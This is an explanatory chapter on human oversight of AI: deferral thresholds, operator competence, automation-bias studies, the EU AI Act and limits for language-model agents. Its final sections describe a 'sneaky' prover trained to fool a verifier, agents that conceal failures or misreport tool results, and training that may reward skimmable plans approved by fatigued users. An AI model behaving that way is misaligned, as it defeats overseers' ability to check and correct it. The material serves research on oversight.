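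Testing matters more as the required reliability rises. Bye notes that an AI system that is right 94 percent of the time may be good enough for some purposes, but acceptable failure rates in nuclear process control are around one in a million. A plant could therefore use such a system only if the plant based its safety claim on the conventional equipment.

The main weakness of input checks is that they usually test each value separately. A model for estimating apartment prices might accept one to five bedrooms and one to four bathrooms, and so accept the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms from the pricing experiments. A developer can add a check for rare combinations, but the system will then reject more cases. Output checks miss wrong answers that look ordinary, as with the X-ray images of welds.

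### Deferring uncertain cases

Deferral restricts a model to the cases where it is most likely to be right and passes the others to people, as the kidney allocation system did when its rules gave no clear answer. In a hypothetical example, a model errs in 10 percent of 1,000 cases, and the organisation lets it decide only the 800 in which its confidence is highest. People decide the other 200.

| | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
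|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Model decides its surest cases | 800 | 4% | 32 |
| People decide the rest | 200 | 12% | 24 |
| Total with deferral | 1,000 | 5.6% | 56 |

At six minutes a case, the staff need 20 hours for the 200 cases and prevent 44 errors, or about 27 minutes per error prevented. Their error rate is higher than the model's overall 10 percent, but the model would have made 68 errors on these cases, a rate of 34 percent. Deferral reduces errors as long as people get fewer than 34 percent of the deferred cases wrong.

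The organisation has to choose a threshold. If p is the model's chance of being right, q is a person's chance of being wrong, and c is the value of the person's time as a fraction of the harm from one error, then passing the case on is worthwhile when

1 − p > q + c

If the organisation would spend up to two hours to prevent an error, six minutes is worth a twentieth of an error, so c = 0.05. With q = 0.12, the software should defer every case in which the model's confidence is below 83 percent. Users deciding whether to accept an output face much the same calculation, but here the software does it, so they don't have to judge the model's reliability case by case.

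The threshold works only if confidence matches accuracy, and it may stop matching when conditions change. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, combined one model that read Reddit posts about the climate with another that used data about their authors, to predict which posts would get high engagement. When they degraded the text, the text model remained confident, so giving more weight to the more confident model did not help, and the combined system was wrong 45 percent of the time. Weighting the models by how far their inputs had moved from the original conditions reduced the error rate to 31 percent. A deferral system should therefore check for unfamiliar inputs as well as low confidence.

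### Assigning a case to the AI or to the doctor

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) suggests that staff should often decide the deferred cases without seeing the model's output. In its experiment, professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not on average, although they were more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

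Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. If a radiologist and the AI both react to the same ambiguous shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The radiologists also took longer when they had the AI's predictions. The researchers calculated that, unless training or a better display corrects these mistakes, the best policy is to give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI support.

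The result fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It also suggests including the patient's history with a deferred case, because the AI lacked that information, whereas an AI output near 50 percent indicates little more than that the case is difficult. The policy also carries a risk because no radiologist sees the cases assigned to the AI, so an error in one of them reaches the patient unless another check catches it. The experiment compared ways of working but did not test the proposed division of cases in a hospital.

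### When people get the hardest cases

Critics of deferral object that it leaves people with the hardest work, as Bainbridge said of automation in general. In the example, staff might err in only 6 percent of ordinary cases. A manager who used that figure for the 200 deferred cases would expect 12 errors and get 24. If staff got 30 percent of the deferred cases wrong, deferral would prevent only 8 errors for the same 20 hours of work. Hard cases may also take longer. At 12 minutes each, the 200 cases would need 40 hours.

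The objection is weaker when different cases are difficult for people and for the model. Both may misread a blurred scan, for example, but an unusual implant may cause errors only in the model's reading. Before introducing the system, an organisation can check whether this is so by having staff decide a sample of deferred cases, without telling them which cases were deferred, and comparing their error rate with the model's.

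The organisation can also add some ordinary cases to the staff's workload. Adding 50 of the model's 800 would take another five hours. Staff would keep some practice with easy cases and see about two of the model's errors (4 percent of 50). Two errors are too few to measure the model's accuracy, but over 20 such batches the organisation would have checked 1,000 cases and could notice if the error rate had doubled.

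### Falling back to simpler models

Deferring cases to people is of little use when too few are available, for example after an earthquake, when engineers have thousands of buildings to inspect. In August 2026 Shakhovska and colleagues proposed that a system should step down to simpler models as conditions worsen. It would start with a full neural network, then use a compact version trained to imitate it, then an interpretable model, and finally a default set of rules. A monitor would select the most complex model that is reliable under current conditions. If no model is reliable, the system would decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

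The researchers tested the monitor and the option of declining to answer, but the sequence of models is so far only a design. One test used 30,066 messages from Telegram channels reporting on the war in Ukraine, and a model that predicted which messages people would forward most. The model's error rate rose from 13 to 35 percent as the news changed over the first months of 2026. Without needing the correct answers, the monitor produced warnings that broadly followed this rise, though over only a handful of months.

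When the system answered only the 70 percent of messages that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 29 to 23 percent. This implies an error rate of about 43 percent on the messages it declined, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. Answering only half of the messages reduced the error rate to 19 percent, so deferral removed many of the worst answers but did not make the system dependable.

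Their other results are a reason for caution about the proposed sequence. They compared five types of model, from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees. Each model gave a set of possible answers designed to include the right one 90 percent of the time. By May, the sets from all five models included it only 80 to 83 percent of the time. A simpler model trained on the same outdated data is easier to follow, but it may be just as wrong. The last step is more promising if its rules rest on something that has not changed, such as the load a damaged beam can carry.

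Stepping down also requires users to learn a separate error boundary for each model, even though they would use the simpler ones only rarely and under bad conditions. The display should therefore show which model is running, and staff need to practise with every model. An organisation that can't provide this practice might do better with a single fallback, such as a printed rule that staff already know.

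### Uses that spread

Any of these limits can work at first and fail later because people find new uses for the system. Bye describes how this could happen in a nuclear plant. Engineers use a language model to search old incident reports. This use needs little regulation because the engineers have time to check the results. Someone then connects the same model to the control room to advise operators during a disturbance, where its output can affect the reactor within minutes.

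Changing a deferral threshold can expand a model's use in an even less noticeable way. Suppose a short-staffed manager changes the threshold so that the model defers 100 cases to staff instead of 200. The model gets 20 of the additional 100 cases wrong, whereas staff would have got 8 wrong. Staff save ten hours, which show up in the next monthly report, but total errors rise from 56 to 68, and the extra errors may never be discovered.

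Locks slow the spread of a system into uses beyond its limits, as permissions do for software agents, but the people who benefit from wider use often control the locks. Tesla, for example, set the limits for Autopilot and also decided how firmly to enforce them. Any change should therefore need approval from someone who does not gain from it. The system should also record each use and its conditions so that an auditor can count the uses outside the limits. Limits that are too tight also cause problems, because staff who are locked out of a system when they need it may copy the data into a tool with no limits.

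Some widening of a model's scope of use is reasonable. EASA expects most of the industry to move from assistance to teamwork and then to advanced automation, and it plans to revisit its ban on the most critical uses as experience grows. In a planned extension, unlike a gradual spread, someone tests the users again first. A hospital that wants its model to decide 900 cases instead of 800 can run it silently on the extra 100 for a few months, while staff still make the decisions, and compare the errors before changing the threshold.

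## Deciding who may use the system, and keeping them competent

Whether people can supervise a system depends on their expertise. A radiologist may notice an error in the system's reading of an X-ray that a general practitioner would miss. A hospital could give the system only to radiologists, or it could train the general practitioners. In both cases it has to check its staff's skills repeatedly, because skills change with use and disuse.

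### Restricting use or training more people

Barring people from a system helps only if their cases are then decided more accurately. Suppose a model errs in 8 percent of cases, and a group of general doctors corrects 10 percent of its errors and spoils 1 percent of its correct outputs. By the break-even formula, 8.1 percent of their final decisions will be wrong. They supervise the model badly, but if they would get 12 percent wrong without it, taking it away would harm patients. A restriction would help if they would get only 6 percent wrong alone, or if they could pass the cases to specialists who correct half of the model's errors and also spoil 1 percent of its correct outputs, which would leave 4.9 percent of decisions wrong.

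Training is worth considering if the doctors can learn to catch more of the system's errors. Suppose a 20-hour course raises the share of errors they correct from 10 to 30 percent. If the system errs in 8 percent of cases, a doctor with 500 cases a year would then let through 8 fewer errors (500 × 0.08 × 0.2), so the course would take 2.5 hours for each error prevented in the first year. If qualified staff can handle all the cases, restricting use to them is simpler and doesn't depend on the course working. But if only two people are qualified and both are on leave, someone else will be tempted to log in with one of their passwords.

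### From a list of skills to an authorisation

Most organisations will need some of both, which means letting many people train and authorising those who pass. Such a scheme has five steps:

1. State what users must know and be able to do. "Understands the AI" is too vague to test. For a score that predicts deaths from pneumonia, the list might include "knows that the score is too low for patients with asthma" and "can rank ten patients by urgency without the score".
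2. Test for it, using planted errors and realistic deadlines.
3. Authorise each person for a particular task and version of the system, and have the login enforce this.
4. Retest at fixed intervals, after a long absence, and after any update that changes where the model fails.
5. Withdraw the authorisation of anyone who falls below the standard, until they pass again. If many people fall below it, the fault probably lies with the system or its display, and the organisation should withdraw the system or narrow its use.

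Testing one person takes more planted errors than a manager might expect. To show with 95 percent confidence, by the Wilson formula, that someone catches at least 80 percent of errors, that person has to catch all 16 planted errors in a test, or 24 out of 25. But someone who catches 90 percent of errors on average would catch all 16 less than one time in five.

A pass mark of 12 out of 16 is more practical. About 98 percent of people who catch nine errors in ten would pass, compared with about 4 percent of people who catch half. Someone who catches seven in ten would pass nearly as often as fail, so the organisation also needs to monitor people at work.

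### Who decides what users need to know

*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, sets out eight general principles. One is that creators of autonomous and intelligent systems must specify the knowledge and skill needed to operate them safely, and operators must meet those requirements. The document also recommends safeguards against incompetent use, such as giving beginners fewer functions. An operator doesn't have to be an expert in everything but should be able to call on people who are.

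The principle is voluntary, and following it goes against makers' own interests, since each requirement reduces the number of possible customers. Ford, for example, lets anyone with a subscription drive hands-free.

US law on medical software takes the type of user into account. Since 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals has not counted as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that it doesn't analyse medical images and that professionals can review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients or their carers doesn't qualify for this exemption, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device. In guidance from 2022, the FDA also denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, partly because professionals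 would have no time to review the basis for the recommendations.

An older FDA rule is similar. A device for the general public must come with directions that let a layperson use it safely. If no such directions are possible, the maker may sell the device only to licensed practitioners or on their orders. Both rules accept a professional licence as evidence of competence, but a licensed doctor may still be unable to tell when a particular program is wrong.

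### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows what can happen when a design relies on users who don't know how it works. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a conventional software function with no machine learning, to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could activate repeatedly.

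On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading from this sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser within seconds and follow an existing procedure, which includes cutting power to the motor that moves it. In a 2019 safety report, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement in both accidents. That failure also set off several other warnings, which competed for the pilots' attention. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and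 had considered the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds.

Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator session. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it.

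After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew knew about the function and cut the power to the motor, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and it crashed. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the system as well as the training. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots, and all MAX pilots have to train for its failure in a simulator.

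### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes three duties concerning users' competence. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it.

| Duty | Who has it | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of their staff | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
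| Article 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Only the first of these duties applies now. The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support literacy, with no obligation to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to its preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. A company can now comply by offering a suitable course, without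 testing whether anyone learned from it.

The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 without rewording them. They will apply from December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Separate laws cover cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery. A high-risk system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

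According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must enable its overseers to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. It must also let them override an output or stop the system. If a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

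The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority" as well as support. Neither article sets a pass mark or requires a test. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody explains how to provide such a person or enforce the rule. The July regulation may eventually help, since it requires the Commission to cover Article 26 in its guidelines on high-risk systems.

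The Act doesn't set a complexity limit either. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that information about a system's capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the requirement that people can interpret its outputs. On this reading, only some fields would need interpretable models. He also recommends that deployers report the weaknesses they find to the provider, who would add them to the instructions for all users.

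### Whether expertise protects

Restricting a system to experts assumes that experts resist bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

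| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly on average, and the other groups rated two or three correctly. Experience helped a great deal in these cases, but even the most experienced group got more than half of them wrong.

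The effect may be larger or smaller in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares radiologists with different levels of experience. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a bulging blood vessel where there was none. On those scans, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI and 23 percent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent among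 very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

In two other studies, people with less expertise also did worse when the AI was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) tested people who interpret X-rays. Wrong AI feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When a label from the AI was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the public 75.5 percent.

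Users who do one part of a task well may not do the next part well. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which 20 trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended what to do next. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI. A test that scored only the classifications would have counted these cases as correct, although the recommendation is what affects the patient.

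### Whether training protects

Doctors who have taken a course on AI can still be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the three cases with errors may have been about twice as large, since the other three recommendations were sound.

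All the participants had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course either before or after the same test.

A follow-up trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a change to the display. The 72 AI-trained physicians again worked on six cases, three of them with wrong recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was likely to be. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, although the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models, so it would help little with an error that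 all three shared.

Training on a specific system's mistakes may work better than a general course. In the earlier StarCraft and assembly-line experiments, people improved by studying or encountering the mistakes of the AI they were working with. A hospital could have staff practise on past cases in which its own system failed, telling them after each case whether they were right. No trial has yet compared the two kinds of training.

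### Whether using AI erodes skill

Users who pass a test may later lose the skills they needed to pass it. Bainbridge predicted this in 1983, and CISA and its partners also warn industrial plants about it in their guidance. The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

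*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compares 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 performed without AI in the three months after, when the doctors used AI for only some patients. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

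However, the patients before and after were different people, and other things may have changed too. The doctors performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 before, so they may have been busier and less thorough. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, also lower than the rate without AI in the earlier period. Either the AI was of little help, or something besides lost skill was reducing detection in those months.

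A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

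| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the trial doesn't rule out a moderate fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors may have been improving with practice, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

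Pedersen and colleagues explain that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might disappear once doctors work without AI again. As a possible mechanism, they cite an earlier study which found that people's eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking polyps for them. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital whose AI may fail without warning, because its doctors would have no time to readjust.

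### Green's objection to oversight rules

Rules that rely on experts, trained doctors and regular users to catch a system's errors may do harm if all of them can miss those errors. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some of these policies restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some require officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review.

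Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because a person seems to be guarding against its errors. An agency can buy a doubtful risk score, and when it harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who failed to override it.

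Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green prefers this to letting algorithms decide alone or banning them altogether. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, adding a human overseer should not make it permissible.

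People sometimes catch the system's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the computer show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. Other information they had about the families may have alerted them. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people improved on the AI in tasks where they were already better than it. These findings weaken the claim that oversight generally fails, but they support Green's demand for evidence in each case.

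Supporters of the AI Act could reply that it requires more than a person who signs off decisions. It mentions automation bias and requires overseers to have competence and authority. This would answer Green only if regulators asked for proof. The new Article 4 lets organisations train people without checking whether the training worked, which increases the risk of a false sense of security.

Green's own remedy has weaknesses too. Members of the public may find a technical justification as hard to judge as caseworkers find a risk score, and a slow review could delay a system that would help people. Because the review would happen before anyone used the system, it could not detect a later decline in the overseers' skills.

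### Monitoring people at work

An organisation can watch for such a decline by continuing to plant errors after the system goes live. Airport security has long done this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling screeners afterwards. In a hospital, the software would have to reveal a planted error as soon as the user accepted it, before it could affect a patient. If a hospital planted one error a month for each of 40 users, it would have 120 results every quarter, enough to judge the group but not each individual.

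Override rates are easier to collect, because software can record how often users reject an output. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes both over-reliance and its opposite, the rejection of AI advice. An override rate can reveal either problem if the organisation knows roughly how often the model is wrong. Suppose an audit finds 50 errors in 1,000 outputs:

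- If users override only 20 outputs, they are missing at least 30 of the errors.
- If they override 150, they are rejecting at least 100 correct outputs.
- If they override exactly 50, they may have found every error or none, so someone has to check a sample of the overrides and of the accepted outputs.

Staff should also do some of the work without AI, as Bainbridge recommended, and the organisation should compare their results with those from before it adopted the AI. Practice alone may not preserve their skill. The Polish doctors performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate still fell. If lost skill was the cause, they might have needed feedback on what they missed, for example from a second doctor reviewing the recordings.

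The organisation should decide in advance which results will lead to a change, because a manager who has already seen the figures can usually find a reason to carry on. The values in this example are illustrative.

| Measure | Retrain staff or narrow the use | Consider widening the use |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, with a target of 80% | The whole confidence interval is below 80%, as with 84 of 120 (61–77%) | The whole interval is above 80% two quarters in a row, as with 108 of 120 (83–94%) |
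| Correct outputs rejected | More than 5% | Less than 2% |
| Corrections made too late | More than 5% | Less than 1% |
| Results without AI | Clearly worse than before the AI arrived | No worse than before |

The organisation narrows the use after one bad result, but widens it only after good results on all four measures. If the results lie in between, it leaves the use as it is and keeps measuring. Where a missed error could kill someone, it should also narrow the use whenever the interval for planted errors extends below 80 percent, even if the average is higher.

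Monitoring can fail if it discourages the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Someone who stops to check an output handles fewer cases per hour, so a manager who rewards speed will get fewer checks. If managers discipline people for missing planted errors, colleagues will start warning one another about them. Overseers may also hand the checking to another AI. McClune cites a September 2026 report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Their override rates could have looked normal, so an organisation also needs to find out whether its overseers are doing the checking themselves.

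## Limits for language models and agents

Nobody can trace how a large language model gets from input to output, so an organisation that uses one has to set its limits outside the model. The organisation can limit what the model writes, what it may do, how fast it works and which tasks it gets.

### Why a complexity limit does not carry over

A language model performs roughly two calculations per weight to produce one piece of a word. A person doing one calculation per second would need more than 6,000 years to do this for a model with 100 billion weights. A model one-hundredth that size would be much less capable, and its calculations would still take about 63 years. Limiting a model's size therefore reduces its capability without making it easier to follow.

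A small readable model can replace a language model only on a narrow task. A scoring system could sort customers' complaints by urgency, but it couldn't write the replies. Simulation tests, in which users predict a model's output, also don't work for language models, because a language model could write thousands of acceptable replies to the same complaint, while a scoring system has only a handful of possible totals.

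In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how oversight has become harder with each generation of systems. People who supervised older systems checked a single prediction or risk score, while those who supervise a chatbot have to judge long texts or programs, which often have no single correct version and may contain invented facts. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. It takes these steps faster than its user can review them, and it may misreport what a tool returned.

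Many agents also write out their reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this text may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, even though it appears to show how the agent got from input to output. Other explanations of black boxes have the same weakness.

| What to limit | Example | Test that helps to set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output | At most 20 changed lines of a contract at a time | How many lines staff can check before they start missing planted errors |
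| Actions | The agent can prepare payments but not send them | Which wrong actions users catch when the agent asks for approval |
| Pace | One deletion every ten seconds | How long users take to notice a mistake and stop the agent |
| Range of tasks | Questions about appointments but not about medicines | How many errors users catch on each type of task |

CISA and its partners advise keeping language models out of safety decisions in industrial plants, a limit on the range of tasks the models are used for.

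### Medical advice for the public

An accurate language model may be of little use to people who don't know what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Participants read about medical problems drawn from ten scenarios. They had to name a condition that could explain the problem and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home.

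*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a study in which language models identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 percent. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent. On both tasks, people with a language model did no better than the group without one.

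The models tested alone were given the full description, but participants chose which details to type in and often left out important ones. They also didn't always adopt the right condition when the model mentioned it. The break-even formula doesn't account for the first problem because it treats the model's error rate as fixed, when a chatbot's error rate depends partly on what the user types.

The three models are now outdated, but a newer one could improve on 94.9 percent by only about 5 points. Any large gain for patients would have to come from the conversation, for example if the model asks about a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned. Newer models may well do this better, and a trial with users could measure how much better.

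*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a newer product without users. It gave 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, to a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool handled classic emergencies such as strokes correctly, but in 52 percent of emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. In some cases where a patient's breathing was about to fail, it advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department.

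The wording of a case also mattered. When a borderline case mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation were about 12 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test affects how often models seem to fail. A hospital should therefore test a chatbot with its own patients, who will describe their symptoms in their own words.

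*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first description and the well-organised cases in most tests. It examines whether models ask key questions first, correct unsafe plans and leave a summary that a doctor can use. A clinic could make the first of these a limit by using a conventional program to withhold any advice to stay at home until the patient has answered a fixed list of questions about warning signs. The advice could still be wrong, but the model would no longer depend on the patient to know which symptoms matter.

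### Training a model to write for its checker

Developers can also try to improve the legibility of a model's output, meaning how easily a given reader can check it. Training a model only to get the right answer can reduce legibility, because the training doesn't reward clear solutions.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this while training a model on school mathematics. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the "helpful" prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions, so it gets better at detecting the wrong ones, and repeat the process.

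During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check solutions also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, even though training had used a small model in their place. But they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work. The same method can therefore produce clear solutions or persuasive mistakes, depending on whether the developer rewards correct answers.

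A model trained for legibility also solves fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone. As in the break-even calculation for simple models, this loss of accuracy is worthwhile only if people catch enough of the errors. For example, if errors rose from 5 to 8 percent of solutions and people had been catching 20 percent of them, they would now have to catch more than half for fewer errors to go unnoticed than before.

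This is an early result, and school mathematics is an easy place to start because every problem has a known answer. A developer training a model to write legal opinions would have no answer key for the verifier. Having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader might avoid some of the accuracy loss, but then someone has to check that the rewrite matches the original.

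Two years later, Mitchell and colleagues still describe legibility as a problem. They cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and others in which agents concealed their failures. Readers who find a text easy to follow may be no better at finding its mistakes.

### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents undermine the oversight they depend on. Users have to get a task done while also supervising the agent, which means keeping track of its plan, its choice of tools and everything it writes. After the agent has asked many times for permission to continue, people develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the task, so they lose skills they would need to correct the agent.

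Even experienced developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Mitchell et al., 2026), a study of developers who use such agents, describes how they rely on rules of thumb to cope with the difficulties of oversight. For example, some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

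Tired users could also make future agents harder to supervise. Developers commonly train language models on people's feedback, and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. If a tired user approves a plan because the explanation sounds good, and the developer counts this as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, in effect producing a sneaky prover by accident. Such summaries and plans encourage even quicker approvals.

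Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Their position paper includes no experiment, and some of its evidence comes from developers' personal accounts or from other uses of AI. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising an agent. The evidence for approval fatigue is more direct, since developers report it from their work with agents.

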